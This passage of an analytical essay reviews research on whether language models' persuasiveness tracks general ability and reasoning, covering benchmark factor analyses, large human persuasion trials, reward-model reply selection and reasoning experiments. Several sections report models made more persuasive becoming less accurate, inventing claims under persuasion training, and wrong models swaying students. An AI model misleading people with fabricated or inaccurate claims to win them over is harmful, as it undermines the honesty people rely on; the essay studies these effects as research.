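Kearns recounts that earlier analyses gave different answers. In 2023 Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models on 34 tasks and found three factors, which they labelled comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into categories from a theory of human abilities, but the categories did not fit. A general factor explained about 66% of the variation, and the only other factor mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge. Also in 2024, Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained about 80% of the variation among 77 models on seven benchmarks.

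Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found many more factors, eight in all, from 60 models and 44 tasks. One was graduate-level reasoning and another was "social and ethical judgment". But their method defines the factors as uncorrelated, so some of the separation comes from the method itself. They also kept every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, a rule that tends to keep too many.

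Much of the disagreement comes from choices about how to rotate factors and scale scores. Rotating a set of factors, like turning the axes of a map, doesn't change how well the set fits the data, but it does change how much each factor appears to explain. In Kearns's own analysis of 19 subtasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When he took account of parameter count and also stretched out differences between scores near 0% and 100%, he instead found two large factors, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Stretching the scores without taking account of parameter count gave almost the same split, so the rescaling probably did more to break up the dominant factor than the allowance for size did.

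### Do social tests form a factor of their own?

The "social and ethical judgment" factor that Maimon and colleagues identified is weak evidence for a separate social ability. Its highest loading was 0.38, on a test of spotting toxic online comments, so it explained about 14% of the variation in that test's scores. The next highest, 0.33, was on MMLU, which mostly tests academic and professional subjects. Language models suggested the factor names, and the loadings don't fully support this one.

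A test of emotional understanding gave the opposite result. *EQ-Bench* (2023) asks models to judge the strength of characters' emotions in written dialogues. Scores correlated at 0.97 with MMLU and at 0.91 with a test of choosing sensible endings to sentences. The paper argues that emotional and general intelligence should be more closely correlated in models than in people, because most models have similar architectures and learn from similar wide-ranging text. A correlation of 0.97 leaves hardly any room for a separate emotional ability, at least one that a written test can detect.

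In *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared 13 models on nine academic benchmarks and a new test of social intelligence. They built the test by turning real problems from a Reddit advice forum into multiple-choice questions, with the most popular advice as the right answer. Some questions concerned influence, such as how a person could get the social outcome they wanted. The social scores correlated less with the academic scores than the academic scores did with one another, and the researchers concluded that social intelligence in language models is distinct from academic intelligence.

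The scores in their table are weaker evidence of separability. One old model, davinci, scored 0.4% on questions with four options, where guessing would give 25%, so it evidently failed to answer in the required form. Among 11 of the other models, the social test correlates at about 0.65 with MMLU, 0.69 with GSM8K and 0.79 with a reading test. MMLU and GSM8K correlate at 0.78 with each other, so the social test is almost as closely related to the academic tests as they are to one another.

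The test is also flawed because GPT-3.5-turbo wrote both the right and the wrong answers, using the forum posts. It then came top with 55.2%, just ahead of the much stronger GPT-4, and may have benefited from answers in its own phrasing. Many of the models' mistakes came from recommending tolerance and kindness however badly someone had behaved, rather than from a lack of knowledge. Xu and colleagues suspect that training for human approval causes this. If so, post-training can lower a social score without affecting the ability to reason about people.

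Social skill looks more separate when models have to hold a conversation. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, scored nine models on emotion questions with correct answers and rated their emotional dialogue through pairwise comparisons. GPT-5 ranked second for accuracy in both Chinese and English, but last for dialogue in Chinese and eighth in English. Kimi-K2 ranked first for English dialogue with middling accuracy. Across the nine models, the published averages for accuracy and dialogue correlate at about −0.1 in English and −0.25 in Chinese.

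Those figures are too imprecise to establish that the two skills are unrelated. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval for the English correlation runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. GPT-5 often responded to distress with a brief acknowledgement and a structured list of solutions. It came last for naturalness in both languages, but second for "emotion regulation" in English. A low overall rating therefore partly reflects a style of reply, which a developer could change much more easily than the model's understanding of emotions. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for models, describes a similar mismatch in older models like GPT-4, which often matched or beat people at understanding emotions but expressed empathy mechanically.

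*EIBench* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It reports using reinforcement learning to train two models, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters, to manage the emotions of simulated users. Their emotional dialogue improved, while their scores on graduate-level science, programming and following instructions changed little and their scores on a difficult mathematics test fell slightly. This suggests that a developer can improve one social skill without improving reasoning. Testing whether this also holds for persuading real people would require a separate experiment, because comforting a simulated user is a different task and the simulator may reward things that people would not notice.

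Together, the studies provide little evidence of a social factor in written tests with right answers, and more evidence of one in conversation. Edward Thorndike drew a similar distinction between understanding people and managing them. Persuasion is more like conversation than like a written test, so a high correlation between scores on a written social test and MMLU is weak evidence that persuasive effects also rise with MMLU scores.

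### Shared processes inside models

Tsvilodub and colleagues followed up the correlation between theory of mind and pragmatic understanding (working out what a speaker means) by switching off parts of 20 models. They wrote pairs of similar stories, and only one story in each pair required the reader to think about someone's mental state. In one pair, a player in a money-sharing game rejects an unfair offer that was really caused by a computer glitch. One question asks what the player believes about the offer, and the other asks how much money the player ends up with.

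The researchers switched off the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of question (the "theory of mind" units) and, for comparison, an equal number that showed no such difference. Averaged over all models and story sets, switching off the "theory of mind" units hurt performance on theory of mind and on understanding what a speaker means more than switching off the comparison units did. Performance on basic language tests did not clearly drop.

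This supports the idea that the two skills share some processes, but three details complicate it. Pragmatic understanding was not reliably harmed more than basic language. Units found with stories about communication, which should have been especially relevant, did not have the predicted effect. Removing some of the "theory of mind" units also damaged entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are as a situation changes. A model may need that ability to work out where a character thinks the keys are, but it would need it just as much in a puzzle without people.

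Removing these units impaired entity tracking, which is evidence against a clean separation between the mechanisms for social understanding and general reasoning. But the effects on a test of reasoning by analogy were less consistent, so social understanding may share processes with some kinds of reasoning and not others. These tasks were all multiple choice. Persuasion also requires producing arguments and adapting them to someone's replies, and it may depend on processes that multiple-choice questions don't involve.

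### Models as a population

Statistical methods for studying people usually assume that the sample represents a wider population. Kearns doubts that language models form such a population. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes quickly. Test scores can also correlate across models for reasons unrelated to shared abilities.

Progress over time inflates the general factor in benchmark scores but does not create it. Models released later are better at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample covers several years. To test this, Krakauer fitted a straight line through each benchmark's scores by release date and analysed how far each model fell above or below the line. Release date alone explained between 47% and 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. With that trend removed, all ten correlations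 among the five benchmarks remained positive, and the general factor explained 77% of the remaining variation.

Removing the trend still leaves differences in model size. A company may release a small model and a large one on the same day, and the large one will usually do better on both mathematics and history. When Kearns separately adjusted for parameter count, the average correlation among his 19 subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Parameter count is only part of scale, so a fuller adjustment might lower the correlation further.

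Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 models to 591 by removing redundant ones. Maimon and colleagues removed 30% of their models at random and recovered much the same factors. Neither step makes the remaining models independent of one another. Common checks such as random removal can miss this dependence because they usually leave some members of each model family in the sample. Leaving out one whole family at a time would be a stricter test.

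The benchmarks are also similar to one another. Two of Krakauer's five were mathematics tests, and all five had definite right answers. In an analysis of only nine models on six benchmarks, the general component explained 62% of the variation, and the correlation between HumanEval and a harder version of MMLU was only 0.04. Both the models and the tests had changed, so the new benchmark alone may not explain the drop. But the size of a general factor depends on which tests and models are included in the analysis.

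Finally, a model's training text may include the test questions. This could strengthen correlations if some developers' data contain many leaked tests, or weaken them if one test leaked and others did not. Adjusting for release date removes this effect only to the extent that leakage grows steadily over time. Testing models on new questions would work better. Persuasion trials are less vulnerable to this problem because they have no answer key for a model to memorise.

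### The missing measure of persuasion

Even recent tests of social intelligence do not measure persuasion. *SocialArena* (2026) divides social intelligence into playing a role consistently, working out mental states and judging what behaviour suits a situation. A model could do all three well without changing anyone's mind. When factor studies include human reactions, these are mostly preferences. Maimon and colleagues compared their results with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Across 13 models, average task scores had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with Arena ratings, while the graduate-level reasoning factor was only weakly related to them. People evidently prefer generally capable models, but Arena votes do not measure whether an answer persuaded anyone.

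No study seems to correlate persuasive effects on people with a general capability score across a broad set of models. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares ways of measuring persuasion, considers some link with capability likely but its exact nature unclear. It also warns that two persuasion measures may agree only because both follow general capability, so their agreement does not establish a separate skill.

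Experiments in which models persuade other models are inexpensive enough to cover many systems. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), larger models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet shifted the stated opinions of a small Llama model more than other models did. This is consistent with a link between capability and persuasion, but the small Llama model was the only audience, and arguments that persuade it may not persuade people.

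Pooling existing human trials has not helped much either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compares five estimates for GPT-3-era models, four for the GPT-4 family and three for Claude 3 models. The GPT-3-era models were 0.06 below the GPT-4 family, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 below to 0.12 above. The paper takes this as a sign that no model consistently persuades better than the others. But the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, because it used only 12 estimates, from trials that differed in many ways besides the model.

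A worked example shows how large a proper study would have to be. Suppose that persuasive skill and general ability really correlate at 0.80 across models, and that general ability has a reliability of 0.95. In the invented trial described earlier, with 250 people per model, the persuasion ranking had a reliability of 0.5. Noise would then reduce the expected correlation to

$$0.80 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.95} \approx 0.55$$

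The 95% confidence interval for a correlation depends on the number of models, $n$. Statisticians usually convert the correlation to $z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$. They then add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to correlations. For a correlation of 0.55 across 12 models, $z$ is 0.62 and the standard error is 0.33, so the interval for $z$ runs from −0.03 to 1.27. That corresponds to correlations from −0.03 to 0.85.

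| Invented study | Expected correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 12 models, 250 people each | 0.55 | −0.03 to 0.85 |
| 12 models, 1,000 people each | 0.70 | 0.20 to 0.91 |
| 48 models, 250 people each | 0.55 | 0.32 to 0.72 |
| 12 models that amount to 6 independent cases, 250 people each | 0.55 | −0.47 to 0.94 |

With 12 models and 250 people per model, a strong relationship between reasoning ability and persuasive skill would often not show up in the data. With 1,000 people per model there is less noise, but the plausible correlations still range from weak to almost perfect. Dividing the same 12,000 people among 48 models narrows that range more, provided that the extra models are not closely related to the first 12.

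## Human trials that vary model size and persuasion training

Researchers can separate the effect of size from that of post-training by giving identical post-training to open models of different sizes, whose parameters anyone can download, and measuring how far each one moves real people's opinions. Two large projects have done this, and the second also trained models specifically to persuade. Neither project measured reasoning, so their evidence on it is indirect.

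### Single messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested the persuasiveness of short written messages in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. They trained 22 open models, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters, on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses. They added GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the strongest commercial models at the time. Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US policy issues, such as assisted suicide and border restrictions. They then asked 25,982 American adults how much they agreed with one of the policies. Some had first read a message from a model or a human writer, and a control group had read nothing.

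A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count, or about 2.9 points (1.26 × ln 10) for each tenfold increase. Returns to size therefore diminish quickly, with the step from 10 billion to 100 billion parameters adding only as much as the step from 1 billion to 10 billion. A curve that levels off at large sizes fitted the data slightly better than this logarithmic one. In direct comparisons, neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters.

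To find out why larger models did better, the researchers tested which features of the messages predicted persuasiveness. A simple score for basic competence did, but length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language did not. A message earned one point for mostly correct English, one for staying on the topic and one for arguing the assigned side. The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 points or fewer did not persuade anyone. Once the analysis accounted for this score, the link between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

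The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they say only that the results are consistent with competence explaining the advantage of larger models. The score could be a proxy for something else that improves as models grow. If competence is the explanation, making models larger can't make them much more persuasive, because GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already earned the maximum score.

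A model that can't stay on topic will fail at both writing an argument and solving a mathematics problem. Any sample that includes very weak models will therefore show some correlation between persuasion and reasoning, even if the two are only weakly related in stronger models. A single 200-word message also gives a model few chances to use strong reasoning, because the model can't answer objections or clear up misunderstandings.

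Persuasiveness varied much more between individual messages than between models. The standard deviation between models was about 1 point after adjusting for size, compared with 3.4 points between messages. Even a mediocre model probably writes some very persuasive messages, so a good way of selecting them could increase persuasion more than using a bigger model.

### Conversations

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, reports three trials in which models conversed with the people they were trying to persuade. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 42,357 people in the UK, who took part a total of 76,977 times. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most of the control group chatted with a model about non-political topics such as cats or office work.

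Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. About two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. By contrast, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found in a smaller study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

To study scale, Hackenburg and colleagues gave ten open models the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. They compared these with seven models that still had their developers' post-training.

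| Models | Extra points per tenfold increase in compute | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Ten with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Seven with developers' post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

For the ten models with identical post-training, the fitted line is approximately

$$\text{persuasive effect} = 0.43 + 1.83\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C}{10^{21}}\right)$$

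where $C$ is the number of computing operations in initial training. Llama-3.1-405B used about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations, so the line predicts an effect of 8.8 points. The measured effect was 8.7. This slope isn't directly comparable with the 2.9 points from the single-message study, which measured size in parameters. Developers usually train a bigger model on more text as well, so compute tends to grow faster than the parameter count.

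The smallest models may account for much of the slope. The smallest Qwen model moved opinion by 1.2 points, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with about 107 times the compute moved it by 7.4, a gain of 3.0 points per tenfold increase in compute. From there to Llama-3.1-405B, the gain was only 0.8 points per tenfold increase. The size of this drop depends on which models are compared. Llama-3.1-8B used almost as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model but moved opinion by only 5.2 points, and the gain from it to Llama-3.1-405B was 2.0 points per tenfold increase. The researchers found that a flexible curve predicted the results for left-out models somewhat better than a straight line, but the difference was not statistically significant.

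Compute predicted persuasiveness poorly among the seven models post-trained by their developers. In the second trial, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o both moved opinion by about 8.5 points, although GPT-4o had used an estimated 15 times as much compute and was much stronger on standard benchmarks. The difference between them has a margin of error of up to 1.7 points either way, so GPT-4o could still be modestly more persuasive. Grok-3 probably used the most compute of any model in the trials, but it moved opinion by 9.1 points, well below the 11.8 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

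The interval around the 0.32 slope is too wide to rule out an effect of scale in commercial models. There were only seven of these models, and most of their compute figures are outsiders' estimates. Still, the slope was significantly lower than the one for models with identical post-training. Either scale adds less at the top of the range or differences in post-training hide its effect.

Two pairs of models of equal scale show how large those differences can be. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, which is slightly more than the fitted line for all 17 models predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. Without the conversations in which a second model helped to choose the replies, the gap was 3.15 points. The other pair started from the same 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, which moved opinion by 6.3 points with the researchers'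 uniform post-training and by 8.7 points with its developer's own. The 95% interval for this 2.4-point difference runs from roughly 0.8 to 4.0.

Size has a different effect when models try to persuade other models. Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, had nine models argue with models playing invented characters, and measured how far the targets' answers changed. Among four Qwen1.5 models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters, larger models were little or no more persuasive, and the one with 7 billion parameters was the least persuasive of all nine. The target's size mattered more, as targets with 7 billion parameters changed their answers the most and those with 14 billion hardly changed them.

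In the human trials, Qwen1.5 models with 1.8, 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters moved opinion by 1.7, 3.1, 5.4 and 4.9 points, respectively. These models had different post-training from Roy's, which may explain part of the contrast. The human results are better evidence about scale because Roy's measure records how much a target's answers changed but not in which direction, so a target that moved away from the argument would count as persuaded.

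### Training a model to persuade

In the second trial, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of persuasion post-training on Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. The simpler method taught the models to imitate successful conversations:

1. The researchers took conversations from the first trial and discarded those from the weakest models.
2. They predicted each participant's final opinion from the starting opinion, the issue and personal details such as age and party.
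3. They kept the quarter of conversations in which opinion had moved furthest beyond the prediction.
4. They trained the models further on about 9,000 of these conversations.

Imitation added only 0.26 points on average, which was not statistically significant, possibly because a conversation can succeed due to the participant rather than the arguments. The third step adjusts for participants' measured characteristics, but someone who happened to be open-minded that day would still make the model's replies look more persuasive than they were.

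The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies. To build it, the researchers made partial copies of 56,283 conversations from the first trial, ending after the first turn, the second turn and so on. They trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial copy how persuasive the whole conversation would be. During the new trial, Llama wrote 12 possible replies to each message from a participant, who saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

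| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |

Across the two models, the reward model added 2.32 points. With it, the 8-billion-parameter model was more persuasive than the 405-billion-parameter model without it, although the larger model had used about 50 times as much compute. The smaller model with the reward model was also about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which moved opinion by 8.6 points in the same comparison.

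A simple formula shows when choosing among replies should work. Suppose that the candidate replies differ in their true effect on the person's final opinion, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, and that the reward model's scores correlate with those effects at $\rho$. If both follow a bell curve, picking the best-scoring of $k$ candidates gains on average

$$\text{gain} = \rho\,\sigma\,m_k$$

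where $m_k$ is the expected highest value among $k$ random draws from a standard bell curve, about 1.63 for 12 draws and 1.87 for 20. With invented values of $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.3$, each choice among 12 replies is worth about 0.5 points. Five such choices would add about 2.4 points if the gains simply added up. Raising the number of candidates from 12 to 20 would increase the gain by only about 15%, but a model whose candidates are all alike would gain nothing.

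The formula may explain why the reward model helped commercial models much less. The reward model made no measurable difference to them in the second trial and added 0.80 points in the third, where it chose among 20 candidate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that heavy post-training makes a model's replies more consistent, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. They also think their method understates what a reward model could do, because every candidate followed the same persuasion strategy and the reward model could not select a better one.

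### Prompts, personal details and claims

Changing the instructions was almost as effective as adding a reward model. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight prompts in each conversation. The basic prompt, which told it only to be as persuasive as possible, moved opinion by 8.3 points on average. A prompt to concentrate on facts and evidence raised this to 10.6 points. Prompts to tell stories or appeal to what other people think made almost no difference. Asking about the person's moral values and framing the argument around them reduced the effect by 0.8 points, and drawing out the person's views before arguing reduced it by 1.5.

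One prompt described several strategies and let the model choose among them. It added 1.4 points, while the prompt that emphasised facts added 2.3. A model with good judgement about people should have done at least as well when it could choose a strategy as when it was given one. Either the models chose badly or few participants would have responded better to a strategy other than facts.

Personalisation also had little effect. Some models received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in the later trials also details such as age, education and party. The researchers tried adding this information to the prompt, the imitation training and the reward model's input. The average gain was 0.43 points, and no method added more than 1 point. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had found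 no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4 messages written for a particular person and generic ones. Argyle and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion.

The small gain from personal information shows that giving a model details about participants adds little to a conversation. It doesn't show that social understanding is unimportant to persuasion, because models that weren't given these details could still learn about participants from what they wrote during the conversation.

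The better predictor was claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Across the eight prompts, claim density and persuasiveness correlated at 0.77, but the interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 more points of opinion change. Claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across experimental conditions, and 75% among models post-trained by their developers. Models' ability to produce claims quickly is also one explanation for why they persuade better than humans.

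Making more claims doesn't always make a model more persuasive. In the third trial, models told to appeal to what other people think made 12 claims per conversation, compared with 4 under the basic prompt, but were 0.9 points less persuasive. The number of claims also explains little of the reward model's success. The reward model led the Llama models to make 1.15 more claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained. It must have been selecting mostly for something else, perhaps more relevant claims or a better tone.

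### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to check 466,769 claims. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, it rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not, but the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate:

- The prompt to use facts reduced the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.
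- That version also made about 13 percentage points fewer accurate claims than the August 2024 version.
- The reward model reduced the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.
- Imitation training, which barely affected persuasion, raised accuracy by 4.9 points.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training at 15.9 points on average, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Models in these conditions made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

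Inaccurate claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate ones were not more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to make up evidence whenever this would help, its persuasiveness did not increase. That was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A model that has to produce 25 claims in nine minutes may run out of well-known facts and start using doubtful ones.

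Accuracy is the closest thing in these trials to a measure of general ability. Among the ten models with identical post-training, larger models were both more accurate and more persuasive, as expected if the two skills grow together. Prompts and post-training raised persuasiveness while accuracy fell. That doesn't by itself show that persuasion is separable from general ability, because a model can become less accurate without losing knowledge. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, had the same knowledge whichever prompt it received, but was less accurate when told to give many facts.

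### From size to reasoning

The trials provide strong evidence that persuasion is causally separable from scale. Post-training, prompts and reply selection all changed persuasiveness while model size stayed the same, and some of these changes had larger effects than a tenfold increase in compute. Concluding that persuasion is also separable from reasoning requires a further inference.

Compute is only a proxy for reasoning ability. Among models with identical post-training, larger ones usually reason better too, so we would expect the slope of 1.83 points if reasoning helped with persuasion. Among commercial models, a smaller one with better post-training can be the better reasoner, so persuasiveness could follow reasoning ability closely and still show almost no relationship with compute. The same problem affects the comparison between the two versions of GPT-4o. The tie between GPT-3.5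 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o is more useful evidence, because the gap in general ability between them is large and well known. But it is only one pair, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to be more restrained on political subjects.

The reward model avoids some of these difficulties because it raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B by 51% without changing the model's parameters. On its own, the small model would still have had the same score on any mathematics test.

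But the small model had help, because the reward model was a version of the much larger GPT-4o. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the replies, and the reward model selected which ones participants read. Together they were about as persuasive as GPT-4o alone, so the small model may have relied on GPT-4o's judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could build highly persuasive systems this way. Those people would need either a large model that they could train as a judge or a small judge that worked equally well, and the trials did not test a small one.

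The reward model's general ability probably doesn't fully explain the gains. In the third trial, the same kind of reward model also improved GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, both of which were already more persuasive than the GPT-4o version in the first trial. The reward model was trained on tens of thousands of real changes of opinion, and seems to have learned something about persuasion from them that general ability alone had not supplied. Training a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B on the same conversations would show how much the reward model's general ability matters.

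Another limitation is that most of the models came out before developers made heavy use of reasoning training, so the trials varied knowledge and fluency much more than the ability to work through a problem step by step. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models from late 2025 were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, whereas older models had been about as persuasive. The newer models are also much better at reasoning, but their developers changed the rest of their post-training too, so comparing generations can't isolate the cause. The ranking of individual models also depended on how the researchers measured opinion. Grok 4 came last when they used a scale with several levels of agreement, but slightly ahead of GPT-4.1 when they reduced the answers to two categories.

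Developers can also train a small model directly on the results of its own attempts to persuade, so that it no longer needs a large judge after training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes doing this with two Qwen3 models, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only the change in a simulated listener's belief. Against a stubborn listener, the average belief shift rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The models also made up more claims. In one set of tests, the number rose from about one per conversation to more than six.

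That reward does not encourage better mathematics or programming, so this kind of training is the most likely to improve persuasion alone. Its weak point is the simulated listener, which may accept made-up claims that a person would question. In the human trials, instructing models to invent evidence did not make them more persuasive. A proper test of causal separability would therefore need human listeners.

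## Experiments that vary reasoning

Trials of model size can't isolate what reasoning adds to persuasion. Researchers can vary reasoning more directly in three ways, which discussions of "reasoning models" often run together:

- Reasoning training changes the model's parameters. A model that has had it may argue differently even when it replies immediately.
- Hidden thinking changes only what happens before a particular reply. The model writes out its thoughts first, and the target sees the reply without them.
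- Visible thinking puts those thoughts in front of the target as part of the message.

Switching hidden thinking on and off is the cleanest test, because the model's parameters stay the same and the target reads an ordinary reply either way. The effects of reasoning training are harder to separate from those of the rest of post-training. Visible thinking makes the message longer, and the longer message may persuade for reasons unrelated to the quality of the model's reasoning.

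### Hidden and visible thinking

In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models persuade one another, three of which could run with thinking on or off. The main factual test used multiple-choice questions from MMLU that the target had answered correctly. The researchers gave the persuader a wrong answer and told it to assume that answer was true and convince others. The target read one message and replied with a single letter. The persuasion rate is the share of questions on which the target switched to the wrong answer.

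Hidden thinking had no consistent effect. On average it lowered the persuasion rate by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B. Zhao and colleagues suggest that thinking may have introduced material that conflicted with the argument. That is plausible for exam questions, because a model that works through one may discover that the answer it has to defend is wrong. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the effects were also inconsistent on matters of opinion.

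When the target could also read the persuader's thoughts, the persuasion rate on factual questions rose by an average of 21 points. To find out why, the researchers took one pair of models, with Hunyuan-7B persuading Qwen2.5-7B, and replaced the thoughts with other text, including padding, random text and a repeated conclusion. Each of these three was as long as the original thoughts, which averaged 362 tokens.

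| Text added to the persuader's message | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's real thoughts | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thoughts on the same question | 32.4% |

Padding added 16.0 points, compared with 19.5 for real thinking, and repeating the conclusion added more than either. Twenty tokens of padding had almost no effect (47.0%), but 1,000 tokens raised the rate to 67.8%. Just 20 tokens stating the conclusion raised it to 62.3%, and stating the conclusion once amid padding worked about as well as stating it ten times. Content also mattered, because thoughts borrowed from Gemini 2.5 Flash made the message less persuasive than no thoughts at all, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to flawed or contradictory reasoning.

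*Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes a similar weakness in models that judge disputed answers. The models were more likely to accept a rebuttal if it contained more reasoning, even when that reasoning was flawed. But a casual objection with no reasoning could be even more persuasive.

When Zhao and colleagues ranked the models in the pairwise tests by their mathematics scores, the stronger models were not noticeably more persuasive. The target's ability mattered more, with weaker targets changing their answers more often. Letting a target think before it answered reduced the persuasion rate by 3.4 points when it read an ordinary message and by 10.4 points when it also read the persuader's thoughts.

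The protection has limits. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) reports that four models gave specious numbers about as much credence as plausible ones, whether thinking was on or off. Experiments with one-sided messages may also understate how much reasoning helps a persuader. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models as legal decision-makers, points out that a single argument can sway a target that is unable to evaluate it. When two sides compete, the target has to work out which argument is stronger, so a persuader that reasons well may have more of an advantage.

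### Do people respond in the same way?

People are unlikely to respond to padding as Qwen2.5-7B did, because they can see that several hundred meaningless tokens add nothing. They can also ask questions and raise objections, whereas the models in these tests had to answer with one letter after one message. Many commercial products also show users only a summary of the model's reasoning.

Experiments that showed a model's reasoning to people found much smaller effects than 21 points. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to decide whether to hire job candidates, both before and after seeing a model's recommendation. When the model had the same information as they did, people agreed with it 88.7% of the time if they saw no reasoning, 90.0% if they saw brief reasoning and 90.7% if they saw long reasoning.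 When people had relevant information that the model lacked, the figures were 77.3%, 81.3% and 81.7%.

Lengthening the reasoning from brief to long barely increased agreement, unlike the extra padding in the model tests. But agreement was already near 90% in the first comparison, so it had little room to rise. The task also involved taking advice about an invented candidate, which is different from giving up a political opinion.

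Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed people answers to difficult science and mathematics problems, half of them wrong. People who saw only the answer judged it correct 57.3% of the time, compared with 64.5% for those who also saw DeepSeek-R1's full thoughts and 58.5% for those who saw a summary. With 25 people in each group and eight problems per person, the margin of error on the 7-point difference is about 10 points either way, so the true effect could be zero.

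In Palod and colleagues' study, acceptance of correct answers rose from 60.9% to 76.0% when people could see the model's thoughts, while acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracy, rose only from about 53% to 55%. They conclude that visible thoughts make people accept answers whether or not they are right, but these figures better support the view that the thoughts are informative.

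Models can still mislead people about facts. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students reasoning questions with two possible answers and let them discuss some of the questions with a model. When students weren't told which answers were right, a model that had been wrong every time still persuaded them 48% of the time. Conversations were substantially more persuasive than a hint that only stated the supposed answer. Qwen2.5-7B responded strongly to a bare conclusion, but people seem to need something more, whether arguments or simply the experience of a conversation.

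### Games of strategic disclosure

A persuader can also use reasoning to choose which facts to reveal. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender with information publicly commits to a rule for what to reveal. The receiver, who knows the rule, updates their beliefs correctly and then makes a decision.

Suppose that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and that a judge convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. A prosecutor who revealed everything would get 30 convictions. Instead, the prosecutor commits to a test that flags every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. That is 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so

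$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{30}{30 + 30} = 0.5$$

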